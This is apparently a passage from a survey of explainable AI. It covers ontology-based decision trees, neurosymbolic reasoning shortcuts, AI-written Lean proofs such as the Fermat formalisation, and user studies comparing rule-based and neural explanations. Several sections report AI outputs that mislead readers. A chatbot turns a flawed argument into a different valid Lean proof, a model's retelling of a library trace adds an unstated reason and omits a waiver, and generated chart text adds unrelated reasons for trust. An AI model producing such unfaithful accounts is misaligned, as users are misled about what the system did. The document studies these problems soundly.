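The researchers trained one network on loan decisions and another on heart disease. They extracted small, medium and large trees from each, with and without the ontology. Sixty-three volunteers, recruited from students, friends and acquaintances, then worked with the trees for one of the two topics. They classified cases, judged statements about which features could matter, and said what someone could do to change an unfavourable result.

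| Task | Correct: ordinary tree / with ontology | Average time: ordinary tree / with ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% / 94% | 43 / 24 seconds |
| Judge a statement | 78% / 90% | 28 / 21 seconds |
| Change the result | 49% / 67% | 117 / 58 seconds |

All these differences were significant. People were also more confident with the ontology-based trees and rated them easier to understand. Fidelity fell only slightly, from 92.8% to 92.6% for loans and from 89.3% to 88.2% for heart disease.

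This is some of the best evidence that the choice of terms affects how well people can use an explanation, but the study compared only six pairs of trees, which differed in their features and layout as well as in how general their concepts were. The researchers allowed for the trees' complexity in their analysis, but one awkward tree could still have influenced the results. The study also measured only how well people understood the surrogate, because every question was about the tree and none asked them to predict what the network would do.

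The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the new trees could not use either. The small loan tree began with gender instead, partly because gender is a broad concept in the ontology. An applicant could conclude that the network uses gender first and ignores credit history, but both impressions may come from the ontology. Someone who acts on the tree could also find that the network still rejects their application.

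Although the method uses general concepts, it keeps some existing features and removes the others rather than clustering them. Stepišnik Perdih and Lavrač (2021) do use an ontology for clustering in *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations*. Their program starts with the features that contributed most to a prediction and looks for broader concepts that cover them, such as a biological process. They demonstrated it on nine biological data sets.

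Experiments like the one by Confalonieri and colleagues are rare. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep learning. Rule sets and decision trees were the most common kind of explanation, and few studies involved human participants.

### Systems that combine networks and rules

Almost half the studies in that review concerned hybrid systems. In a typical neurosymbolic system, a neural network turns raw data such as images into symbols, and a logical program reasons with them. The program's trace records its actual reasoning steps, and the network only has to produce the symbols.

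Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use this division to shorten explanations. One of their examples compares two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101. A network reads each digit separately, and a rule concludes that the first number is not greater than the second. The explanation works backwards:

1. The program finds a minimal set of digits that guarantees the conclusion. The first digit of each number is enough, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4.
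2. It then looks for a sufficient reason for each of these two digits, meaning the pixels that guarantee that the network reads them as 0 and 1.

The other four images need no explanation. The researchers do the same for a puzzle based on Pacman, where a network labels 25 cells and a program finds the shortest path that avoids the ghosts. Only the start, the goal and the ghosts that make the path longer need explaining. The method depends on the network labeling each image independently.

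Many neurosymbolic explanations consist only of the first step. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. The symbols may not mean what their names suggest.

They give the example of a driving system that has to stop for red lights and pedestrians. During training, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since the car should stop in both cases. The system then stops correctly in front of a pedestrian, but its trace reads "the light is red, so stop". Every logical step is valid, but the explanation is false. The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but still has to stop for people.

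Marra and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. It can occur whenever the training data give only the final answer and several meanings of the symbols would produce it. In an extreme case, a network is trained on three images of digits with only the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

One remedy is to train the network on labels for the symbols, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", but someone has to provide those labels. Users can also correct wrong symbols when they notice them. The second step of Paul and colleagues' method might help them notice, since the pixels behind "red light" could turn out to belong to a person. But someone would have to look at those pixels, and people have little incentive to look when the trace already gives a plausible reason.

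## Machine-checked mathematics: correct proofs that are hard to read

The driving system's trace was false because the network had learned the wrong meaning for "red light". Formal mathematics avoids this problem by giving every term an exact definition and having a program check every step. The resulting proofs are extremely reliable but can run to millions of lines. AI systems wrote many of these proofs in 2026, and few people could read them through.

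### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, which Lean accepts only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that hundreds of people have written and reviewed.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives a small example. If a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof has two steps:

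1. a ≤ c, because a ≤ b and b ≤ c.
2. a ≤ c + 1, because anything that is at most c is also at most c + 1.

Lean treats a proof as a program. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose that "chain" is the general fact behind step 1 and "raise" the one behind step 2, and that h₁ and h₂ are proofs of the two assumptions. The whole proof is then

raise(chain(h₁, h₂))

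This expression is a proof term. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each function receives the kind of input it needs and that the final output proves the stated theorem. Swapping h₁ and h₂ would give "chain" inputs that don't match, and the kernel would reject the term.

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that build the terms. The omega tactic, for example, settles questions of whole-number arithmetic and writes the details into the term. The kernel checks the finished term, so nobody has to trust the tactic.

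As de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval*, a theorem is certain only if its Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means. Someone still has to check that. But a reader who just wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the statement and its definitions and skip the proof.

The proof term is less helpful to a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true. The kernel has to check the central idea and the routine bookkeeping in the same way, so the term doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't record why someone chose this approach to the proof, which is the kind of knowledge Clancey called strategy.

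Formalising a theorem can even lead mathematicians to a less helpful argument. De Dios Pont and colleagues found the original proof of one of their own theorems extremely difficult to express in Lean, so they worked with language models to find a more elementary proof. They describe the new proof as "perhaps less illuminating", and published both.

### Thirteen million lines for one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first complete proof in 1995. Bailey (2026) writes in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that the proof was about 129 pages long, relied on many earlier results and took months to verify.

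In August 2026, AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude proved the theorem in Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's technical report, the proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) gives the total as about 14 million lines. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose platform the agents used, notes that the proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

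Comparing the 13 million lines of code with Wiles's 129 pages is partly unfair, because the agents also had to prove earlier results that Wiles could cite. Still, nobody would read that much code to learn why the theorem is true, and Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a human project to formalise the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he explains that the agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, while his project uses a more modern proof. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true and already had the ideas behind this proof in a readable form.

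For many newer results, the only proof is one an AI system wrote. OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics contains 524 projects and 26 million lines of Lean. Aryal reports that about 42% of its main results have a Lean formalisation. To understand these results, people need a shorter account, which a person or a program has to write.

### Turning Lean files into articles

Two papers describe this work for proofs by AxiomProver, a system that takes a theorem in ordinary language and produces a Lean statement and proof. The theorem in *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) concerns which prime numbers divide certain fractions called Bernoulli numbers. Its Lean proof has about 3,500 lines, more than 1,000 of which prove a consequence of a classical theorem that the article cites in a sentence.

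Chen and colleagues say that writing the article was "not a matter of reformatting". Lean code spells out every rewriting step, side condition and separate case, and it often follows whichever route the library makes easiest. The human authors had to understand the code, work out the ideas behind it and write an article that made those ideas clear. Biswal, Ono and Zhang (2026) describe the task in almost the same words in *Chebyshev Quotients, Demazure Multiplicities, and Dyck-Path Models*. People wrote both articles without AI.

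Much of this is leaving out steps, which is safer here than in MYCIN's tetracycline rule because the omitted steps are still in the Lean file or the literature, where a reader who doubts one can look it up. However, finding the main idea takes more than deleting lines. If the Lean proof uses a convenient but unenlightening argument, even a perfect selection of its steps will give the same argument.

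### Which steps to leave out

For simple problems, a program can make the selection. At the level of basic rules, solving 2x + 3 = 11 takes many steps:

1. 2x + 3 = 11
2. (2x + 3) − 3 = 11 − 3
3. 2x + (3 − 3) = 11 − 3
4. 2x + 0 = 11 − 3
5. 2x = 11 − 3
6. 2x = 8

Dividing by 2 takes several more. A textbook would print only 2x + 3 = 11, 2x = 8 and x = 4.

Poesia and Goodman (2022), in *Left to the Reader*, looked for a way to choose these key steps automatically, because both too much and too little detail can confuse a student. They compared several ways to shorten the solutions of an AI agent that solved equations using basic rules. One kept steps that differed greatly from the step before. Another kept the steps the agent had been most uncertain about. A third treated sequences of rules that recurred across many solutions as skills, and showed the points where the agent switched from one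 skill to the next.

People judged the skill-based solutions most useful. This makes sense in the example, where steps 2 to 6 all belong to the operation "subtract 3 from both sides". The method combines clustering with removal by merging steps into a larger unit and then removing everything inside it. But people can find a solution useful without learning from it, and research proofs have far fewer familiar routines than school algebra.

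### Measuring how much a proof could shrink

Aryal measured how well AI-written proofs use the shortening available to them. He compiled 96 randomly chosen OpenAI projects and compared their proof terms with those in Mathlib. He also included two human research projects in the comparison, because Mathlib's contributors polish its proofs more than most people would.

The measurements concern intermediate claims, which serve the same purpose as the lemmas added to ontology justifications. In the small example, a ≤ c is an intermediate claim. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a proof can do without such claims, because each use of a claim can be replaced with the claim's own proof. This makes the proof longer, since a claim used five times is then proved five times.

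A claim therefore shortens a proof only if it saves more than it costs to state. For a claim that has a proof of size s and is used u times, Aryal's condition is

(u − 1) × s > u + 1

A claim with a proof of size 10 that is used twice passes, because 10 is greater than 3. A claim used once always fails, because the left side is zero. The claim a ≤ c is used once, so including it makes the two-step proof slightly larger.

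Aryal then asked how much of the possible saving the authors achieved. Let S be the size of a proof with every claim written out in full, A its size with the best selection of the author's own claims, and G its size if every repeated part worth naming had a name. The realised share is

log₂(S ÷ A) ÷ log₂(S ÷ G)

Suppose S is 400, A is 200 and G is 100. The author's claims halve the proof once, but it could have been halved twice, so the realised share is 50%. For a whole collection, Aryal sums the numerators and denominators separately across all proofs before dividing.

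| Proofs of at least 10 steps | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Are larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Available compression realised | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, for proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The last row leaves out proofs that call tactics such as omega. These tactics write long, repetitive passages into the proof term, and no author can name the repeated parts. Such tactics appear in 21% of OpenAI's proofs and 4% of Mathlib's, which explains only part of the gap. Even without automation, OpenAI's proofs contain claims that save nothing and omit others that would save something.

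### What the percentages mean for a reader

The difference between 40% and 13% comes mainly from how often the proofs contain any claims. Among proofs with at least one claim, about 85% of OpenAI's and about 76% of Mathlib's are larger because of their claims. Most claims in both libraries are used only once. They organise a proof without shortening it, which may well help readers follow it.

The possible savings are also small. On average, naming every worthwhile repetition would shorten OpenAI's fully written-out proofs by about 8% and Mathlib's by about 3%. Only 1.1% of OpenAI's proofs could have been halved in length this way but were not. Savings this small don't explain why AI-written proofs are hard to read, though the realised shares are still good evidence that AI systems and people organise proofs differently.

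Aryal's method also counts a repeated part only if the copies are identical. Mathematicians usually write a lemma in general terms and apply it to different cases, much as "parent" covers both fathers and mothers in a family tree. The method cannot detect the savings from such general lemmas, so it provides little evidence about clustering. Aryal did not test whether people found the more compressed proofs easier to understand.

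### First impressions that did not survive

Several of Aryal's early findings changed when he added controls:

- OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's, with a median of 27 steps per theorem against 18.5. Most of the difference comes from their greater use of automation.
- OpenAI's proofs seemed to offer slightly more room for shortening through their own claims. Without automation, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.14).
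- With 67 of OpenAI's projects, the lemmas shared within a project seemed to save more than Mathlib's did. With 94 projects, this difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

One problem was in the measuring program. A theorem limits how much certain proofs can grow when their claims are written out, but more than half of the relevant Mathlib proofs appeared to exceed that limit. Aryal traced this to errors in the program and corrected them, after which every proof was within the limit.

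The human research sample also comes from only two efforts. Aryal had to compile everything with the same version of Lean, which excluded some proofs written for older versions. Longer proofs were more likely to fail to compile, so the remaining sample is skewed towards short ones.

### A correct Lean proof of a wrong argument

Readers often get a written proof together with a Lean file that supposedly confirms it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why the Lean file may not confirm the written argument. Their simplest example is the theorem that

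p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot the following argument and asked for it in Lean:

1. The roots of p are −1, which counts twice, and 1, which counts once.
2. Therefore p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².
3. Both factors are at least zero for x ≥ −1, so p(x) is too.

The theorem is true, but the argument is wrong. At x = 0, p(x) is 1, whereas the formula in step 2 gives −1. Step 3 is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorisation is

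p(x) = (x + 1)(x − 1)²

The first factor is at least zero when x ≥ −1, and the second is a square. The chatbot found this factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but a user who saw only that the file compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

In another example, the written proof was correct, but the chatbot returned a different proof. Both times the chatbot had to produce code that Lean would accept, and Lean cannot check whether the code follows the written proof.

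### Four derivatives or five

The same thing happened on a much larger scale with OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to these equations can blow up, meaning that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. It published a long paper and a Lean formalisation.

One step in the paper concerns an operation, written N⁻¹, that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. The paper limits the size of the result and its first m derivatives in terms of the original function F. The closest Lean theorem gives a similar limit, but needs one more derivative of F:

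| Version | To control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, it uses |
|---|---|
| Paper | m + 4 derivatives of F |
| Lean | m + 5 derivatives of F |

The Lean estimate is weaker than the paper's. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are small but the next one is huge, only the paper's estimate gives a useful bound.

The two versions differ because they sum different infinite series. The terms shrink like 1/k³ in the paper and like 1/k⁴ in the Lean proof, where k measures distance from the origin on a two-dimensional grid. Any power above 2 makes such a sum finite, so both approaches can work. The mismatch is therefore not evidence that the paper's estimate is false, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

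The mismatch affects only the written account, not the theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own estimates throughout and the kernel has checked every step. A mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate has to check the paper's argument for it, because the Lean theorem doesn't establish it. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in an estimate involving pressure, where the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

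In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to make a similar comparison. The Lean proof broadly follows the classical strategy, but some intermediate results are narrower than those in the cited papers or use different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error.

A written proof that uses a different argument from a Lean proof is an unfaithful account of it by the definition used for MYCIN, even when both proofs are valid. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, but that result covers all possible texts. Checking a particular paper against its Lean file is laborious, as their own comparison shows, but possible.

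### Linking written steps to Lean steps

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written proof and uses Lean to let readers experiment with it. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any integer x greater than 2. A reader can move a slider to x = 5 and see the proof worked out for 24 = 4 × 6. At x = 2, which the theorem excludes, the factors of 3 are 1 and 3. The argument fails because one factor is 1, and the interface marks the steps that no longer hold.

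The system prepares a proof in four stages:

1. A language model writes a Lean proof that follows the order of the written one and states each intermediate result as a named claim.
2. A second model links each written step to the matching part of the Lean proof.
3. The system compares what Lean knows before and after each step. This shows which earlier results the step depends on, and readers can click on a statement to see them.
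4. Lean runs the proof on particular numbers, and the system inserts the results into short templates beside the text.

A language model writes the templates, but Lean supplies the numbers, which leaves less room for error than letting a model freely retell a solver's output. Aryal's measure would often count the named claims in stage 1 as redundant. They make the Lean proof longer, but without them the system would have less to show the reader.

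The links can be wrong. In one proof from the study, the system correctly recovered 19 of 22 dependencies. For the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 when n is odd, the written proof factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof replaced n with 2k + 1. As in the cubic example, the steps don't match, so the links have nothing suitable to connect.

### Sixteen readers and a chatbot

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the system with 16 computer science students. Each student spent 15 minutes on one pair of related proofs with the explorable version and 15 minutes on another pair with ordinary text and the chatbot Gemini. They then answered questions from memory.

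An instructor, who did not know which tool the students had used, compared their descriptions of the proofs. The instructor preferred those written after using explorable proofs in 78% of comparisons for the first task and 90% for the second. The other results were mixed:

| Measure | Explorable proof | Text and chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of other answers (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 | 0.001 |
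| Proof steps put in the right position | 59% | 64% | 0.69 |
| Felt successful (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 0.012 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 3.6 | 0.099 |
| Would use the tool in future (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.11 |

The gain in correct answers is large for such a small study, and it is a better sign of understanding than the students' ratings. Students liked e-Proofs, an earlier project that added visual links to proofs, but it did not measurably improve their comprehension.

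The instructor's preferences are harder to interpret. In one comparison, the instructor chose an answer full of equations over one in plain words, saying the second was imprecise. Students who had just seen many worked equations may have been more likely to use equations in their answers, whether or not they understood the proof better.

The study also cannot show that the improvement came from Lean. Students tried an average of 10.8 examples in the explorable version but asked Gemini only 2.8 questions, and one never used Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that trying examples quickly could explain the benefit, but they argue that the formal proof made this speed possible. For simple arithmetic, an ordinary calculator behind the same slider might have worked as well. Testing a version with the slider but without Lean would help separate Lean's effect from the effect of trying examples quickly.

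All the proofs were short and dealt with whole numbers. The researchers had to adjust their prompts several times to prepare the first pair. They did not test what students remembered later or whether the students could prove something similar. Nobody has yet tried the approach on a proof like Fermat's, where a reader would first need help deciding which of 29,511 theorems to look at.

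## Symbolic and neural explanations compared: understanding, trust and reliance

Many researchers expect people to understand and trust a system more readily if it reasons with explicit rules than if it uses a neural network. Few experiments test this, because most compare different explanations of a single system. The experiment closest to a direct comparison used a robot that reasoned in both ways.

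### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a robot to open medicine bottles, some of them with safety caps. It learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. Two parts of the robot's software used these demonstrations:

- A symbolic planner learned which orders of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, were likely to open a bottle.
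- A neural network used the forces on the robot's gripper to predict what a person would do next.

The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times. It succeeded about equally often with either part alone, and significantly more often with both.

The researchers then randomly assigned 150 people to five groups. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. The first group saw only the videos. The second also saw the planner's actions appear step by step as the robot moved, and the third saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased. The fourth saw both displays. The fifth read a short summary after each video, for example that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times each.

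Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Symbolic plan | 81.9 | 64% |
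| Touch display | 75.7 | 54% |
| Both | 82.6 | 64% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |

People who saw the symbolic plan trusted the robot more (p = 0.027) and predicted its behavior better (p = 0.004) than people who saw no explanation. The touch display alone made no significant difference to either measure. But the symbolic and touch groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that the symbolic explanation was better than the neural one. The trust results would not remain significant after a simple correction for all ten pairs of groups, which would require p to be below 0.005. Only the improvements in prediction from the plan, alone or combined with the touch display, would meet that threshold.

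The prediction task also favoured the plan, because the plan showed people the names of the actions they later had to choose from. People with the touch display had to work out which forces went with which action.

The text summary improved predictions (p = 0.036) but did not increase trust. Edmonds and colleagues counted accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, but this result is a good reason to treat the two separately. It is unclear why the summary did not build trust. It was less detailed than the step-by-step plan and came after the video instead of during it.

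Participants in the bottle experiment did not have to rely on the robot, and two videos gave them little to base their trust on. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) found that the effect of a robot's explanations faded over repeated trials, until people trusted it equally with and without them. Participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes in trust, so a single rating like the one in the bottle experiment could miss them.

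### Rules and weights for the same network

Later studies have mostly kept the system the same and varied the explanation. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, explained small neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible, using six attributes. Both kinds of explanation were surrogates for the network:

- The rules were a decision tree whose questions compared an attribute with a threshold.
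- The weights came from a linear model, which multiplies each attribute by a number and adds up the results. The class depends on whether the total is positive or negative.

A third group saw rules on some questions and weights on others. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that knowing about wine or mushrooms would not help.

The study analysed 340 people recruited online. Another 300 had failed a comprehension check, so the results describe people who could already follow this kind of explanation. Participants first predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. In another 40 cases, they had to change one attribute so that the network would change its answer. The clearest differences were these:

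| Task | Correct with rules | Correct with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict wines from memory | 64% | 72% |
| Predict mushrooms with the explanation in view | 79% | 66% |
| Change the result for a wine | 27% | 44% |

The paper concludes that rules are harder to recall and apply than weights, but the mushroom result favored rules. The main difficulty with rules was remembering them. With mushrooms, accuracy fell from 79% to 64% when people could no longer see the rules, while people who had learned weights did about as well from memory as when they could see them. The researchers suggest that rules suited the mushrooms because the attributes affected the result less linearly and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

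Interviews with 24 students help explain the problem with memory. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall each attribute and its threshold in order. A single wrong number can lead to the wrong branch. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. With weights, a person often only needs to remember roughly which attributes count for or against a class.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of how people use the explanations. It simulates what they remember and assumes that they choose the strategy with the highest value:

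value = chance of a correct answer − γ × expected time

Here γ (gamma) is the value a person loses for each second a strategy takes. Suppose that one strategy is right 73% of the time and takes 11 seconds, and another is right 71% of the time and takes 9 seconds. If γ is 0.02, the first has a value of 0.73 − 0.22 = 0.51 and the second 0.71 − 0.18 = 0.53. Someone who weighs time this way will choose the second strategy, though it is slightly less accurate. The model predicted that people who had seen both kinds of explanation of the wines would similarly favour following the tree, which was faster, over using a rough impression of the weights, which was slightly more accurate.

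The model's simulated accuracy in predicting the network closely matched the participants' accuracy across 12 conditions (a correlation of 0.91). But the researchers had fitted the model to each of these participants, so this did not test it on new people.

The study also varied explanation length. Trees had two or three levels, and linear models had three or six weights. Length had no significant effect, which suggests that shortening an already short explanation brings little benefit.

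### Loan decisions and house prices

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared more formats, but used a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, rather than a neural network. Each tree consists of explicit tests, but the model had 100 trees, too many for anyone to read in full.

In the main part of the study, 288 people each decided whether to accept eight loan applications. Some had no AI advice and some had advice without an explanation. The rest saw advice with one of four explanations:

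- three similar applicants
- the contribution of each attribute to the prediction
- an if-then rule that should match the model's prediction at least 95% of the time
- three counterfactuals, meaning changed versions of the application that would get the opposite answer

No explanation made people's decisions significantly more accurate at the study's threshold of p = 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015). Participants found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations, but when they saw them with correct advice, they relied more on the AI and reported less effort.

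The confidence score shown with the advice had a clearer effect. People followed the AI more often when its confidence was high, and found those decisions easier. Relying on the confidence score was a poor strategy here, because the AI was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases but in three of the four low-confidence cases. The researchers had deliberately included many mistakes, so this does not show that the forest's confidence is misleading in general.

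In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of counterfactual with 236 people who estimated house prices. They treated the AI as a black box and did not compare neural with symbolic systems. A point counterfactual might be that the predicted price would exceed €400,000 if the house had 120 square metres. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 115 to 140 square metres. The range resembles clustering because it covers many values that lead to the same result, and like "water or mud" in the plant experiments, it gives the reader extra information.

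Other participants saw importance scores for each attribute, or no explanation. Only people with interval explanations came significantly closer to the true price than people with none. They also chose the AI's estimate over their own significantly more often. The paper calls interval explanations superior to the others, but also reports no significant differences between the types of explanation.

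Röber and colleagues treat the price estimates as a measure of understanding. However, participants could see the AI's prediction and might have done well by staying close to it. In the next part of the study, they had to predict the AI's answer without an explanation, and no group did significantly better than another. The interval explanations seem to have helped people use the AI's predictions, but there is no sign that people learned how the AI worked.

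Relying on the AI was generally sensible because people tended to make larger errors on their own. When the researchers hid three of the ten attributes of a house, all groups relied on the AI most of the time, and the explanations no longer made a significant difference.

### Agreeing with an AI that is wrong

More reliance is harmful if people also follow bad advice. In 2023 Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions Under Different Levels*, examined this with two neural networks. One read handwritten digits, and the other judged whether a review was good, average or bad. The researchers tested three styles of explanation, named after kinds of reasoning:

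- Inductive explanations showed three similar examples, from which people had to work out a general pattern.
- Abductive explanations highlighted the parts of the image or text that mattered most, and people had to infer why.
- Deductive explanations stated which features supported the answer.

Each style is named after the reasoning it should encourage in people. For reviews, the deductive explanations listed the ten most important words for each possible judgement, with their weights. These explanations were not logical traces, and the networks did not reason deductively.

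In the study, 659 people each classified one digit and 665 each classified one review. Everyone first saw the network's answer, which was sometimes wrong. When the network was fairly certain about a digit, people who saw similar examples agreed with it more often than people without an explanation (p = 0.006). They were also less accurate (p = 0.002), mainly because they followed the network when it was wrong. Highlighted pixels made people agree less often (p = 0.007) without significantly affecting their accuracy. For reviews, all three explanation styles increased agreement when the network was uncertain, but none significantly changed accuracy.

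The digit results have an important weakness because each style used different images. For each combination of difficulty and certainty, a style had only one image that the network had misread, so an unusually misleading digit could have made similar examples look more persuasive than they are. Using the same images for every style would solve this.

The explanations also did little to reveal the networks' uncertainty. People recognised it in only about 22% of the cases where it was high.

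Other evidence on examples is mixed. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading study in which similar examples again led people to follow a confident but mistaken AI more often than highlighted features or rules did. But Cau and colleagues cite a nutrition study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people made better decisions with examples than with general rules when the AI was wrong. Participants still trusted the AI more with rules.

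Length can also make an explanation more convincing. In 2020 Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgements of how plausible people found rules learned by a computer. Participants had no strong preference for short rules, and in some subject areas they slightly preferred longer ones. One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a general one that includes it. In the classic example, many people think a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. An extra condition might similarly make a rule seem more plausible if it appears to fit the conclusion.

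The study measured how convincing people found the rules, not whether they could use them. Removing irrelevant details could therefore make an explanation quicker to apply but less persuasive.

### Predicting a system without seeing inside it

What a system does may matter more than whether it is neural. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment on social media rankings, people correctly predicted 85% of an algorithm's choices when it followed a single familiar concept in the way they expected, but only 54% otherwise. The first group of algorithms included a language model that rated writing quality, while the second included a program that ranked posts by the share of their punctuation that was commas. People predicted even the least predictable algorithm in the first group far more accurately (80%) than the most predictable one in the second (62%).

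Nobody could follow the calculations behind the language model's ratings, whereas the comma program was simple enough to describe in one sentence. But participants saw only examples. If they had also been given that sentence, they might have found the comma program the easier of the two.

### Asking a language model to retell a trace

Language models can turn a solver's output into readable text. A developer typically gives the model the trace, the rules and a description of the reader, and tells it not to add anything. The model can leave out routine steps, merge similar ones and adapt its wording to the reader. These omissions and mergers have none of the formal guarantees that exist for removal and clustering in answer set programs.

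Suppose that the library gives Dana's trace to a language model, which writes:

"We have blocked your account because you owe €12 on a book that is 30 days overdue. We charge €0.40 a day to encourage members to return books promptly. We block an account when its debt reaches €10."

This is easy to read, but it has three faults:

- The actual rule blocks debts of more than €10. From this text, Dana would wrongly conclude that paying €2 is not enough to lift the block.
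- The reason for the daily fee is not in the trace. It may be true, but the language model has added it.
- The text leaves out the fee waiver, which would have prevented the block.

The wording gives Dana no reason to suspect any of this. The library can look for such faults by checking the text against the program:

1. Split the text into separate claims and translate each one into the terms of the program.
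2. Ask the solver whether each claim follows from the facts and rules. "A debt of exactly €10 leads to a block" does not. The claim about encouraging members cannot be translated because the program has no term for it, so it needs a separate source.
3. Change each fact in the trace and run the program again. If the result changes, the text should cover that fact. With a waiver, for example, Dana could borrow again, so the text has to mention it. One phrase can cover several facts, as "30 days overdue" does for the due date and today's date.
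4. Test any general statement on other members within the range it is supposed to cover.

The first step, translating the claims, is the weakest. If a language model can see the original rules while it translates, it may turn "reaches €10" into "is more than €10" and hide the mistake. A chatbot did the same when it turned a faulty argument about a cubic polynomial into a correct Lean proof. It is safer to translate the text without access to the rules and compare the translation with them afterwards.

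Developers can also give the language model less freedom. MYCIN's templates always followed the rule, and the explorable proofs took their numbers from Lean. A library could fix the wording of amounts, limits and exceptions, and let the model write only the sentences that connect them. The text might be less fluent, but the model would have fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Generated text and people's ratings

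In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested how people respond to this kind of text. The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, explained charts rather than solver traces. The charts were about the behaviour of machine learning models. One showed which attributes raised a patient's predicted risk of death, and another highlighted a suspected defect on a circuit board.

The 128 participants saw seven charts with and without the generated text. They rated how much they agreed that they understood the model and trusted its prediction. On a five-point scale, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were significant. People who rarely used such explanation tools gained the most, and people whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust.

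These ratings do not show that the text was faithful, because someone can agree with "I understand how the model works" after reading a clear explanation that is wrong. The researchers looked over sample texts while developing their instructions to the language model, but the experiment did not compare accurate explanations with inaccurate ones or test whether participants had understood the charts.

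The text also contained reasons for trust that were not in the charts. The language model had instructions to end with how the tool helps its users and to include any known improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards included a finding from an earlier study that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That finding is useful, but it doesn't explain why the inspection model flagged a possible defect on this board. Statements like this may account for some of the extra trust.

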